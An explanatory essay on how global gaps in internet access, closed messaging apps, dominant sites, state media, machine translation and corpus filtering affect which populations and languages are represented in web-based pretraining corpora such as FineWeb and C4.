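# How global inequality in internet access shapes whose voices fill pretraining corpora

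## The steps between a person and a pretraining corpus

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers first train the model to do this on a pretraining corpus, a body of writing that often contains trillions of tokens, and then tune it into a chatbot or a coding assistant. Most of the corpus usually comes from the web, so how much of it a given population wrote depends partly on who has an internet connection and who writes in public. It also depends on a series of decisions engineers make about which web pages to keep.

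### How a web page becomes training text

The usual starting point for a pretraining corpus is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 for researchers who could not afford to collect the web themselves. Its crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves a copy of each page, gathers a new sample about once a month. The November 2026 archive holds 2.2 billion pages. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers, but *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) points out that this takes a good deal of money and expertise. Common Crawl cites a Mozilla Foundation count which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

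Common Crawl's archive is neither the entire web nor a representative sample of it, as the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) explains. The crawler prioritises domains that many other sites link to, and some large sites block it. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data "has always been biased towards English content".

Developers clean the archive before training on it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the archive's text was gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates. FineWeb, an English corpus that the company Hugging Face released in 2024, illustrates current cleaning methods. Penedo and colleagues took 96 Common Crawl snapshots and extracted the readable text from each page's raw code, because Common Crawl's own text-only files kept too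 many menus. They removed addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, then kept pages that language-identification software scored at least 0.65 for English. Filtering for repetition and other signs of poor quality left about 36 trillion tokens. Deduplication, which kept one page from each group in a snapshot that were roughly 75% alike or more, cut the total to 20 trillion. A last set of quality rules, including one that discards a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, left 15 trillion.

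The team decided whether to keep each rule by its effect on models. They trained more than 70 small models, identical apart from their data, and compared their scores on English-language tests of common sense and school knowledge. This is a sensible way to build a good English corpus, but it doesn't account for whose pages a rule removes.

Other teams have used different filters. Raffel and colleagues built C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from the text of a single month, April 2019. They required a 0.99 probability that a page was in English, dropped every line that did not end in a full stop or similar mark, and dropped any page containing a word on a list of obscenities. This left about 750 gigabytes. When Penedo and colleagues tested the line-ending rule by itself, it removed around 30% of the tokens, and they left it out of FineWeb. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023)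 reports that the English-only rule removed about half of the documents, filtering halved what was left, and deduplication halved it again, leaving roughly one document in eight.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built *FineWeb2* from the roughly 60% of documents that had failed FineWeb's English test. They sorted these documents with an identifier that covers some 1,880 languages. They set the score thresholds and many of the filters separately for each language, because a rule about average word length that suits English doesn't work for Chinese, where words have fewer characters. In a final sampling step, they counted documents up to ten times if they were of kinds that the filters rarely removed. The result is 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 language-script pairs, only 203 of which have at least 10,000 documents.

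Outsiders know all this because the makers published it. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) came with an uncleaned copy of C4, so that others could compare the text before and after filtering. Nobody outside the leading laboratories can make that comparison for the models most people use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what developers disclose, lists training data among the areas where companies are most opaque.

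On 2 August 2026, the EU began enforcing a rule that requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, the AI Accountability Lab's tracker of these summaries, lists 80 of them and a further 46 models that seem to need one but lack it. It gives the Swiss open model Apertus an A for transparency and gives OpenAI, Google and Anthropic C+ or C. Most providers name Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and none lists the websites it crawled, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). That is too little detail to work out a population's share of a corpus. Measured shares therefore exist only for open corpora, and shares for the leading laboratories' models have to be inferred from them.

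### Small losses multiply

Before a crawler can collect a page, someone must be online and publish something on the open web, meaning pages that anyone can read without logging in, rather than in a messaging group. The crawler must then fetch the page, language identification must label it correctly, and it must pass the filters. Finally, the developer gives the text a sampling weight, which sets how often it is drawn in training relative to everything else.

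Suppose a group could contribute an amount of text *A*, and that a fraction *r*₁ of it survives the first step, *r*₂ of the remainder survives the next, and so on. The group's contribution to the corpus is then *A* × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ, multiplied by the sampling weight. Its share of the corpus is that contribution divided by the total for all groups.

In a hypothetical example, writers in a city and writers in a rural district have equal amounts of text to publish, and each of five steps lets through 90% of the city's text and 60% of the district's. After all five, 59% of the city's text remains (0.9⁵) and about 8% of the district's (0.6⁵). The city's advantage grows from 1.5 to 1 after one step to more than 7.5 to 1 after five, and the district, which began with half of the text, supplies 11.6% of the corpus. Raising the district's rate to 90% at one step, such as crawling, would increase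 its share only to 16.5%.

In real chains, the steps are not independent. Each rate applies only to text that reached that step, and the people who get online in a poorly connected place may well be richer and better schooled than their neighbours. If so, their pages could pass the later steps about as often as anyone's, and the surviving 8% would overrepresent richer, better-schooled people. Unlike the other factors, the sampling weight can exceed one, because a developer can repeat a small group's text. But repetition cannot restore writing that never reached that step.

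*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues, under the heading "Size Doesn't Guarantee Diversity", that even an archive as vast as Common Crawl may not reflect the range of ways people see the world. Because internet access is uneven, the paper argues, online text overrepresents young people and people in developed countries. Developers narrow the range further through the sites they draw on. The corpus for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment and uneven moderation make such platforms less welcoming to marginalised people. Those who set up elsewhere, such as older people blogging against ageism, attract fewer links, so a crawler is less likely to find them. Filters then remove some of the text that remains. The paper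 recommends that developers choose text deliberately and seek out communities with little presence online, instead of collecting everything and filtering it afterwards.

Bender and colleagues argue for the direction of the skew in who is represented, but they don't establish its size. Their evidence comes from platform surveys and ethnography, not a count of who was in a corpus, and they described what else GPT-3's filter removed as "unmeasured (and thus unknown)". They claim only that a corpus's size is poor evidence of its diversity, which is hard to dispute but doesn't imply that a smaller corpus would be more diverse. Most of their examples also concern groups within the United States and Britain, so extending the argument to whole countries and languages requires separate evidence.

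### Three things "voice" can mean

How well a corpus represents a group's voice can be measured by the language of the text, the place or group its author belongs to, or the people the text is about. A corpus can do well by one of these measures and badly by another.

FineWeb2 includes a remarkable number of languages, but much of its text in the small ones comes from the Bible or Wikipedia. In 70% of its language–script pairings (1,320 of 1,868), more than half of the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia domains. A translated Bible contains nothing about what its readers think of their government or the price of maize. Wikipedia is somewhat better, since speakers of the language may have written the articles, but an encyclopedia has little room for first-hand testimony. Penedo and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to a real shortage of online text and partly to the language identifier,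 because for many languages the Bible was the only clean text available to train it.

When a newspaper columnist in Nairobi writes in English, her work adds to both the text by Kenyans and the text about them, but a count by language groups it with a blog from Ohio. A British travel writer's account of Nairobi adds only to the text about Kenyans. Such text can be plentiful and still lopsided. Bender and colleagues observe that media outlets tend to pass over peaceful protest in favour of dramatic or violent events, and that movements with little documentation or press coverage do not appear in the data.

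Language is by far the easiest of these to count, because software can detect it from the text, though not always correctly. An author's location is harder to determine. In its published statistics, Common Crawl assigns country-code domains, such as .ke for Kenya, to continents, but it cannot do so for .com or .net. Figures by language are therefore more common than figures by author, but this does not mean that language matters more.

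### The representation ratio and its baseline

A corpus that is 4% Hindi might have too little Hindi or plenty, depending on the baseline used for comparison. The representation ratio is a group's share of the corpus divided by its share of a stated baseline, which is hard to choose. A ratio of 1 means parity, and 0.5 means the group has half the share the baseline would suggest.

The Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI) publishes two such ratios for the web as a whole, not for any corpus. Its *Cybergeography* defines "virtual presence" as share of content divided by share of population, and "content productivity" as share of content divided by share of connected speakers. The July 2025 figures below come from its *Indicators for the Presence of Languages in the Internet* (2025), which counts second-language speakers.

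| Language | Web content | Speakers | Internet users | Content ÷ speakers | Content ÷ internet users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20.08% | 14.13% | 15.48% | 1.42 | 1.30 |
| Chinese | 19.04% | 14.48% | 17.57% | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| Hindi | 3.77% | 5.68% | 4.27% | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 4.08% | 4.36% | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Japanese | 2.23% | 1.15% | 1.55% | 1.93 | 1.43 |

Hindi's share of content is about two-thirds of its share of speakers and almost nine-tenths of its share of internet users. The ratios differ because Hindi speakers are less likely than average to be online. Hindi's share of internet users is 0.75 of its share of speakers, and 0.88 × 0.75 gives 0.66. Comparing content with speakers therefore covers every step, including getting online, while comparing it with internet users covers only the later steps. The comparison with internet users is the right one for judging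 whether a crawler or a filter treats Hindi fairly, but not for judging whether models learn from humanity in proportion, because it leaves people who are offline out of the baseline when they are already missing from the corpus. For Arabic, the ratio to internet users is the lower of the two, because Arabic speakers are slightly more likely than average to be online.

OBDILCI puts its margin of error at ±20%, so Hindi's 0.88 is compatible with parity but its 0.66 is not. Changing the baseline therefore turns a clear shortfall into one that may not exist. The estimate is also somewhat circular. OBDILCI models the amount of content in a language partly from the number of connected speakers, on the theory that supply follows demand, rather than counting pages. A ratio near 1 against internet users therefore partly reflects that assumption.

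World population is a different baseline, suited to comparing countries because a person normally lives in one country at a time. It works badly for languages because someone who speaks both Hindi and English belongs in both rows of the table. Counting only native speakers would shrink English's baseline and raise its ratio.

Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2026), uses a different standard in *Q2 2026 Update*, writing that the dataset should be "representative of the open web". A corpus could meet that standard and still reproduce every inequality in who writes there. The standard is also hard to apply. About 40% of the documents in the snapshots behind FineWeb and FineWeb2 were classified as English. That is twice OBDILCI's estimate of English's share of web content (20%), but only 0.8 times its share of websites (49.5%) according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics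 of content languages for websites* (2026). Documents, modelled content and websites are different units, so neither comparison is very reliable, but one suggests that English is overrepresented in the snapshots and the other that it is underrepresented. Sites that publish in several languages may explain part of the gap. *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators*, which describes OBDILCI's model, argues that counts which overlook these sites hugely overestimate the presence of English.

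## Who is online, and who among them publishes

A ratio of content to internet users is only as accurate as the count of users, which usually comes from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ITU (2026) estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion do not. The words of people who are offline can still appear on the web when a journalist quotes them or a newspaper posts their letters, but they cannot publish there themselves.

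### The access gap

Whether people are online depends heavily on where they live and how much money they have. The table compares the 2026 figures with those in ITU's *Measuring digital development* (2025), which counted 6 billion people online and 2.2 billion offline. The 2026 figure for Africa comes from AfriqueITNews' *L'Afrique reste la région la moins connectée au monde* (2026), a trade-press report on the ITU's regional estimates.

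| Share of people using the internet | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| World | 74% | 76% |
| High-income countries | 94% | 93% |
| Low-income countries | 23% | 32% |
| Africa | 36% | 42% |
| Men | 77% | 79% |
| Women | 71% | 74% |
| Aged 15 to 24 | 82% | 86% |
| All other ages | 72% | 74% |
| Urban | 85% | 82% |
| Rural | 58% | 63% |

The ITU revises its earlier estimates as countries send in new data, so the difference between the two columns is not a year's change. For example, urban use appears to fall in a year when global use rose. The jump in low-income countries is just as suspect. In the 2025 edition, internet use was growing by 7.4% a year in the least developed countries, a UN category that overlaps heavily with the low-income group. At that rate, use in low-income countries would have risen from 23% to about 25%. Most of the remaining increase probably comes from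 new data or from changes in which countries the group includes.

Household surveys are expensive, and relatively few countries run them. For the others, the ITU estimates internet use with models based on mobile subscriptions, prices and national income per head, among other indicators. Its figures are probably least reliable for the countries with the fewest people online, and some of the relationship between income and internet use is built into the method. A gap of 61 percentage points is much too wide to be an artefact of the method, but dividing a corpus share by these figures carries their error into the result.

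According to ITU (2025), 96% of people who are offline live in low- and middle-income countries. Access is also unequal within those countries. In Africa, 45% of men and 38% of women use the internet, as do 52% of people in towns and 23% in the countryside. The 2025 edition put rural use in low-income countries at 14%, and found that people aged 15 to 24 in those countries were 1.9 times as likely to be online as everyone else. The pool of possible authors there is therefore younger, more urban and more male than the population.

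Lack of network coverage explains little of this today. The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reports that mobile broadband reaches 92% of Africans but that only 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own, according to allAfrica's *Despite Africa's Digital Progress, 64% Usage Gap Poses Challenge for Policymakers* (2026). The GSMA attributes the gap to the cost of devices, limited digital skills and a lack of relevant local content and services. The ITU's 42% is higher at least partly because it includes people who go online with someone else's phone. Few people would draft an essay on a borrowed phone, even if they can use it to look up a football score.

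### Reading and writing on a poor connection

In poor countries, people who have their own internet connection almost always have a mobile one. Low-income countries have 0.6 fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people, compared with 39 in high-income countries. Even if each subscription served a household of six, fixed broadband would reach less than 4% of people in low-income countries.

Mobile service in these countries is also slower and much more expensive relative to income. 5G networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income ones. TechAfrica News (2025) puts mobile speeds in low-income economies at 30% of those in high-income economies, and fixed speeds at 20%. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1% of national income per head, about five times the world median and three times the 2% target set by a UN-backed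 commission. Someone who earns half the average would pay about 12% of their income. In a low-income country, a fixed line, where available, costs more than a quarter of average income. People ration their use. An average mobile subscription carries 3.4 gigabytes a month in low-income countries and 20 in high-income ones.

Text itself needs almost no bandwidth. A 1,000-word article in plain English takes up around 6 kilobytes, so 3.4 gigabytes could carry more than 500,000 of them. Writers use data mainly for the work around the text, such as searching, checking facts, loading a blog's editing page, uploading photographs and coming back to answer comments. An article that takes five minutes to read may also have taken an afternoon to type, perhaps on a phone. A poor connection is therefore likely to suppress long public writing more than reading. This is an inference from how people write,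 and the ITU's traffic figures cannot test it because they combine everything that people send and receive.

The type of connection appears to matter. In 2025, a fixed line in a low- or middle-income country carried between 248 and 310 gigabytes a month, about half the 505 in high-income countries. Traffic per mobile subscription was eight times as high in high-income countries as in low-income ones. Fixed-line subscribers in poorer countries seem to use their connections freely, although many are presumably businesses and well-off households that would use more data anyway.

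### From user to author

Nearly everyone who gets online sends messages, but fewer people publish. In every country that reports the data, at least three-quarters of internet users have basic communication skills, which a person can show by making an internet call or sending a file. ITU finds that fewer users have content-creation skills, especially in low- and middle-income economies. Much of what internet users write stays inside closed apps, where crawlers cannot read it.

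Even the content-creation figures overstate the number of authors. A person counts as having "basic" content-creation skills if they have done any one of several activities in the past three months. These include uploading something they made, but also copying and pasting or using a simple formula in a spreadsheet. Only 46 countries supply the data.

Surveys that ask people about publishing give a better idea of who does it. Schradie (2011), in *The digital production gap*, studied ten ways American adults produce content, from websites and blogs to discussion forums and social media. Her logit models estimate how the odds of doing so vary with one characteristic, such as schooling, while holding others constant. A class gap remained even among people already online. Schradie attributes it partly to control over digital tools and partly to habits of using the internet and handling information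 that come more easily to people from privileged backgrounds. If she is right about the tools, the gap should be wider where people share phones and few own a computer, although her American data cannot confirm this.

*The Participation Divide* found that relatively few of the young adults who made videos, music, writing or artistic photographs shared them online. Young adults whose parents had more schooling were more likely to create something. Men were much more likely than women to post what they had made, but this difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for internet skills. Skill is therefore a plausible cause of the gap, and teaching might reduce it. Whatever the cause, a crawler collects only what people post, so the work these women did not post is missing from the corpus.

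Researchers who surveyed a random sample of the British population got different results from the American ones. They divided online content into skilled, social and entertainment, and political content, and argued that earlier researchers had been wrong to treat it all as one thing. A reply suggested that the discrepancy might come from differences in the respondents' ages, the timing of the studies, the countries, or whether the studies covered the general population or only internet users.

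Surveys of the whole population count people who are offline, while surveys of internet users do not, so the two would give different answers even if everyone behaved identically, just as a representation ratio changes with the choice of baseline. The type of content also matters, since a blog about council politics supplies far more tokens than a holiday video. But all of this evidence comes from rich countries, and it is unclear how similar the sizes of these gaps are in Nigeria or Bangladesh.

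### Does content follow access?

If content grew in step with access, connecting the remaining 2 billion people would eventually close the gap by itself. OBDILCI's estimates cannot test whether content grows this way, because they are partly based on the assumption that it does. Wikipedia is a better test because its software logs every edit and many of its articles include the coordinates of the place they describe.

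Mark Graham, an internet geographer at Oxford, and his colleagues Hogan, Straumann and Medhat counted the Wikipedia articles with coordinates in 44 languages. Europe and North America accounted for 84% of them (New Statesman, 2014). Antarctica had 14,959 articles, more than any country in Africa. Japan had just over 94,000, more than the 88,342 for the entire Middle East and North Africa.

*What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content?* (Graham, 2014) uses regression models to predict the number of articles about a country from its population, broadband availability and the number of edits that people there made. These three factors explained a large part of the variation, including much of the thin coverage of sub-Saharan Africa. But most of the Middle East and North Africa had fewer articles than predicted, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, both rich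 and well connected, had far fewer.

The effect of broadband is hard to isolate in a model like this. Broadband leads to more articles partly by enabling more people to edit, so a model that includes edits as a separate variable will understate its total effect. But well-connected countries also tend to have more universities, newspapers and libraries, which may explain some of the effect attributed to broadband. The articles counted are also those about a country, and people elsewhere may have written many of them.

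In a later regression on where Wikipedia's contributors are, which is closer to the question of authorship, broadband again had a clear positive effect, but not a proportional one. Above roughly 450,000 broadband connections in a country, the effect of additional access kept increasing. Because this threshold is a number of connections, not a share of the population, it favours large or rich countries. If the figure refers to fixed lines, a country with today's high-income rate of 39 lines per 100 people reaches it with a population of about 1.2 million, while a country with the low-income rate of 0.6 would need 75 million.

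Graham's explanation for the increasing returns is that existing content makes it easier to produce more. Editing an article is easier than starting one, and a community of editors can teach newcomers and share the work. Wikipedia also bans original research and requires sources for important claims, so an editor whose town has no published history or newspaper archive may have nothing to cite. Graham contrasts Britain, Sweden, Japan and Germany, which have benefited from this cycle, with places that may never reach a critical mass of editors. Contributors in the world's economic peripheries also tended to edit articles about its richer centres, so new editors there would add text by people in poor countries but not much about them.

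*Uneven Openness* (Graham and Hogan, 2014) still concludes that the spread of broadband will make the decisive difference in the Middle East and North Africa, with some local exceptions, but it also recommends support for editors who are already active. The two positions fit together if broadband is necessary but not enough, which seems the best reading of the limited evidence. These models compare countries and do not follow a country as its people come online. They also predate much of the recent growth in phone-only access, and they describe an encyclopedia with unusually strict rules. Blogs and forums have no ban on original research, so their threshold, if they have one, may be much lower.

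Content is also likely to trail access because the people who connect last are on average poorer, more rural and less schooled than those who connected first, and Schradie's evidence suggests they are less likely to publish. If so, the average new user will add less public text than the average existing user, at least at first.

### The language an author chooses

New authors do not always write in their first language, partly because another language may reach more readers. A Kenyan blogger can reach readers across the country and abroad in English, but only a small fraction of them in Dholuo, a language spoken mainly around Lake Victoria. Graham suggests that the size of the potential audience may encourage Wikipedia's editors in the same way. Schooling also matters. Where secondary schools and universities teach in English or French, many people learn to write at length only in that language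 and keep their first language for conversation. Typing in a first language can also be inconvenient. For example, standard Yoruba spelling uses tone marks and dotted letters that an ordinary English keyboard lacks.

The choice to publish in English can also reinforce itself. The GSMA listed a lack of relevant local content among the barriers to going online. If people stay offline because there is little to read in their language, the audience for that language stays small, and bilingual authors have another reason to choose English.

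As a result, a count by language will miss some of the text that better access brings from Kenya. But it does show when people who can write only in Dholuo are missing. They are likely to be older and less schooled than their bilingual neighbours, and an English blog from Nairobi is a poor substitute for what they would have said.

### The archive lag

New authors in any language will be slow to appear in corpora, because developers combine more than a decade of crawls, many from when far fewer people were online. In 2014, about half of Africans outside the Mediterranean countries lived without mobile broadband coverage. That share fell to 25% by 2019, and 9% of Africans lack coverage now, according to allAfrica's *Only 9 Percent of Africans Now Remain Outside Internet Coverage* (2026). C4 was built from an April 2019 crawl, so it contains nothing by people who came online later.

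In a simplified example, two regions have equal populations and every internet user writes one page a year. In the first, 93% of people are online throughout. In the second, the share rises at an even pace from 27% in 2020 to 42% in 2026, matching Africa's share in those two years. The second region writes 31% of the pages in 2026, but only 27% of all the pages written over the seven years.

Old pages also stay online, and crawlers can fetch them again. Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each FineWeb snapshot separately, so a page that has been up for years can enter the corpus many times. If the crawler in the example fetched every page once a year and no page ever disappeared, the second region's share would drop to just under 26%.

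In this example, the access gap alone lowers the region's share of the text from half to 31%, and the lag lowers it by about five more percentage points. The lag's effect would be larger for a corpus that reached back to 2014, or if new users took several years to start publishing. A developer could reduce the effect by giving recent crawls more weight or by removing repeated pages across the whole archive. The leading laboratories' training summaries are too vague to show whether they do either.

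## Closed apps, dominant sites and the open web

Many people who come online write every day, but only in apps that crawlers cannot access, so none of their writing reaches a corpus. In languages where few people publish outside these apps, much of the text a crawler finds can come from state media, Bible sites and translation software.

### Writing that stays inside apps

A WhatsApp message has no public web address, and the app encrypts it so that only people in the chat can read it. Crawlers therefore cannot collect these messages, even from a village group with hundreds of members. Facebook has some public pages, but it asks visitors to log in before they can read much, and its terms forbid automated collection without permission. Meta, which owns both services, trains its own models on public Facebook posts. Open corpora contain very little of this text, so auditing them cannot show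 how much Meta's models have learned from it.

For people who connect only by phone, these apps can account for much of their internet use. WhatsApp carried about half of all internet data in Zimbabwe in 2017, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). Photos, voice notes and calls use far more data than text, so the app's share of what Zimbabweans wrote online could have been higher or lower.

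Some Facebook users did not think of it as the internet. Quartz's *Millions of Facebook users have no idea they're using the internet* describes Indonesians who told a researcher that they never went online, then talked enthusiastically about the time they spent on Facebook. In African survey data, another researcher found more Facebook users than internet users, a gap equal to 3% to 4% of mobile phone users. Quartz also asked people whether they agreed that "Facebook is the internet". Between 55% and 65% did in Nigeria, India and Brazil, against 5% in the United States, according to The American Genius' *Millions use Facebook, but don't think they use the Internet. Huh?* Agreeing with that statement is a much looser test than denying that you use the internet, which may be why the figures for those three countries are so much higher than 3% to 4%. This evidence dates from the 2010s, so it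 is a poor guide to how common this view is today.

Mobile operators made these apps more attractive through zero-rating, which means not charging for the data that a chosen app or website uses. Facebook's Free Basics was the best-known scheme. Supporters hoped it would bring people online and lead them to the rest of the web. In *Much ado about nothing* (2016), Research ICT Africa thought this might happen to some extent, and cited Facebook's claim that half of Free Basics users were paying for data within a month.

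A survey by the Alliance for Affordable Internet (2016) supports the claim less than it first seems to. *Is Zero-Rated Internet Access Connecting the Unconnected?* (Vota, 2017) describes the sample as 8,000 mobile internet users in eight countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Only 10% had ever used a zero-rated plan, ranging from 21% in Bangladesh to less than 1% in Nigeria. Of those who had, 28% had since switched to a paid plan and 35% used both kinds, so most were paying for a plan. But 88% had been online before they tried zero-rating. The 12% who first got online through it were about 1.2% of everyone surveyed.

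Zero-rating probably did more to shape where people write than to bring them online. Ipsos' *New survey explores key benefits of zero-rating* (2021) reports on a Facebook-sponsored survey of adult mobile phone users in Peru, Nigeria and Pakistan. An average of 67% knew of zero-rating offers, which here included some paid data packs. One of the main benefits was staying connected after running out of data between top-ups. Someone in that position can post to a zero-rated social network but cannot open the editing page of a blog. Wikipedia Zero, which gave free access to the encyclopedia, was an exception because it led people to an open site.

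### How Wikipedia and Reddit gain weight

Individuals who publish openly still write a good deal of training text. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) labelled the web domains behind three open corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. They estimate that blogs supply between 16% and 23% of the tokens in each, with wide margins of error. In a random sample of domains, 71% belonged to organisations or individuals and another 15% were blogs. By contrast, among the 2,000 domains that supply the most tokens, half are news sites, 12% are social media or forums, and 11% are encyclopedias or databases.

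Wikipedia gains further weight during training. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* that developers typically train several times on text they consider high-quality, such as books and Wikipedia articles. If an encyclopedia makes up 1% of a corpus and the developer uses it three times and everything else once, its share of the training text rises to almost 3%.

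Volunteers do most of Wikipedia's editing, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of editors in the Wikimedia Foundation's latest survey identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse. Editors' locations are less well documented. In the older maps of the Oxford Internet Institute's *Visualising the locality of participation and voice on Wikipedia*, about three-quarters of the edits to articles about Europe, North America and Oceania came from within the same region, but outsiders wrote most of the content about some other regions. Editors in sub-Saharan Africa made 67% of their edits to articles about their own region, not far below the 73% to 80% for editors in Europe, Asia and North America. They were interested in writing about their region, but there were too few of them to write most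 of Wikipedia's content about it.

Reddit influences pretraining corpora through its links as well as its posts. OpenAI built WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, from pages linked in Reddit posts that had earned at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). A few votes on an American discussion site could therefore decide whether a page from Lagos or Lahore was included. Some developers later trained quality filters to prefer pages like those in WebText, which extended Reddit users' preferences to sites those users had never seen.

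The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,022 American adults more recently than the 2016 survey that Bender and colleagues cited, though the older survey is closer in time to WebText. About 26% of respondents use Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, according to MediaPost's *It's A Social Dilemma*. Search Engine Journal puts the share at 48% of adults under 30, 6% of those 65 and over, and 40% of those with a college degree. Pew found that men are still more likely than women to use the site. The survey covers people who use Reddit, not the smaller group who post links, and it includes nobody outside the United States.

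Reddit has also become less open. In 2024 it licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI and began blocking crawlers that had no agreement with it, so open corpora built since then may contain less Reddit text than those two companies' corpora.

### State media, scripture and machine translation

Governments publish large amounts of news online, usually without a paywall. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of it ends up in corpora. The researchers identified the web domains of outlets in a database of state and public media, then extracted every page from those domains in FineWeb and FineWeb2. They kept countries with more than 10,000 pages and languages with more than 100,000 pages from any source. This left 118 million articles in 114 languages, though about half of the articles were repeats from different crawls.

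The database grades each outlet's independence. Li and colleagues reduced its seven grades to two, controlled (like Russia's RT) and independent (like the BBC). The table lists some of the languages with the highest shares of state media in FineWeb2.

| Language | Share of pages from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
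| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Amharic | 6.5% | 43.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

Russian has far more state media pages than any of these languages, but they make up only 1.0% of its text, and in Chinese the share is 0.2%. A high share therefore depends as much on how little everyone else publishes as on how much a government does. It is not always a bad sign. A Māori broadcaster pays Māori speakers to write about current events, which translated Bibles don't cover. The Hausa figure is harder to interpret. Most Hausa speakers live in Nigeria and Niger, but much of the independent text probably comes from Hausa services run by the BBC and other European broadcasters. If so, editors abroad decided what that text would cover, even if Hausa speakers wrote it.

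State outlets can also widen the gap between languages. South Africa's state outlets contributed 3.75 million pages in English and about 21,000 in all other languages, although the rule that excluded small languages may have lowered the second figure. The study misses governments that rely mainly on radio and television, so India's state media barely appear in it.

Religious text is most prominent in languages with even less writing online, such as the many in FineWeb2 that depend on Bible and Wikipedia domains. Penedo and colleagues' count of those domains doesn't separate scripture from encyclopedia articles, and it leaves out sermons, tracts and the texts of other religions. In better-resourced languages, religion seems to be a minor topic. Thompson and colleagues had professional linguists sort by topic 10,000 English sentences that also appeared on the web in at least one other language.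 Religion accounted for 3.4% of the sentences found in one other language and 5.4% of those found in eight or more languages, including English. The contrast makes sense because missionaries translate the Bible into many languages that have few other books and no commercial translation software.

Where translation software does exist, it produces a different kind of text. Thompson and colleagues studied this with ccMatrix, a dataset that pairs sentences of similar meaning from 32 Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. They merged pairs that shared a sentence, so an English–Spanish pair and an English–Portuguese pair with the same English sentence became a group of three. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

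Of the sentences that had a translation, 57.1% belonged to groups of translations in three or more languages. Only 9.4% of the English sentences in the underlying crawls had a translation, so this figure doesn't describe the web as a whole. The groups averaged 8.6 languages for the ten languages with the least data and 4.0 for the ten with the most. Software that estimates translation quality gave sentences in two languages an average score of 74.5, and those in eight or more 68.3. Few publishers would pay people to translate an article badly into eight languages, so Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of the large groups, and that machine translation makes up a large fraction of the web in lower-resource languages.

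That conclusion is persuasive but indirect, since the researchers did not identify individual pages as machine-translated. They also could not calculate what share of all text had a translation in the 36 smallest languages. Common Crawl may exaggerate the pattern, because it follows links and many pages link to their own translations. However, the makers of another translation dataset told the team that when they used simple rules to remove the output of common translation plug-ins, they lost most of their text in low-resource languages that popular translation systems support.

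Much of the translated material was of little value. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the English sentences found in two languages and 40.1% of those found in eight or more. The researchers searched the web for 100 of the latter and found that the vast majority came from low-effort articles, on topics like deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The articles seemed to have been written first in English, probably to earn advertising money. Counting text by language would attribute translations into Swahili, for example, to Swahili speakers, even if none had been involved.

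Translation has become cheaper and better since 2020, so the share today is probably higher. It is also harder to measure. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) tests software for telling human translations from machine ones, including in Swahili and Afrikaans. But for those two languages, the test translations came from the same four systems as the training examples, so the results cannot show whether a detector would recognise the output of the many other systems, including old ones, found on the web.

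### Sites that refuse crawlers

A website's owner can ask crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Common Crawl's crawler, for example, is listed as CCBot. Compliance is voluntary, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites tests in which the crawlers of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta complied.

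Few sites objected to AI training until OpenAI published its crawler's name in August 2023. Longpre and colleagues tracked the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 domains from January 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma came from domains that fully barred at least one major AI or archiving organisation's crawler. By April 2024, the share was 5% to 7% overall and 20% to 33% among the largest domains. It rose fastest among news sites, from 3% of their tokens to nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted around half of all tokens, but most crawlers ignore them.

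The refusals affect later corpora but not those three, whose text Common Crawl had already gathered. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in 2025 and found that 9.5% blocked CCBot and 10.6% blocked OpenAI's GPTBot. Among the top thousand, 25.2% blocked GPTBot. In their sample of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages, more than 20% of the tokens that Common Crawl had collected before 2024 came from domains that now bar CCBot from the same pages.

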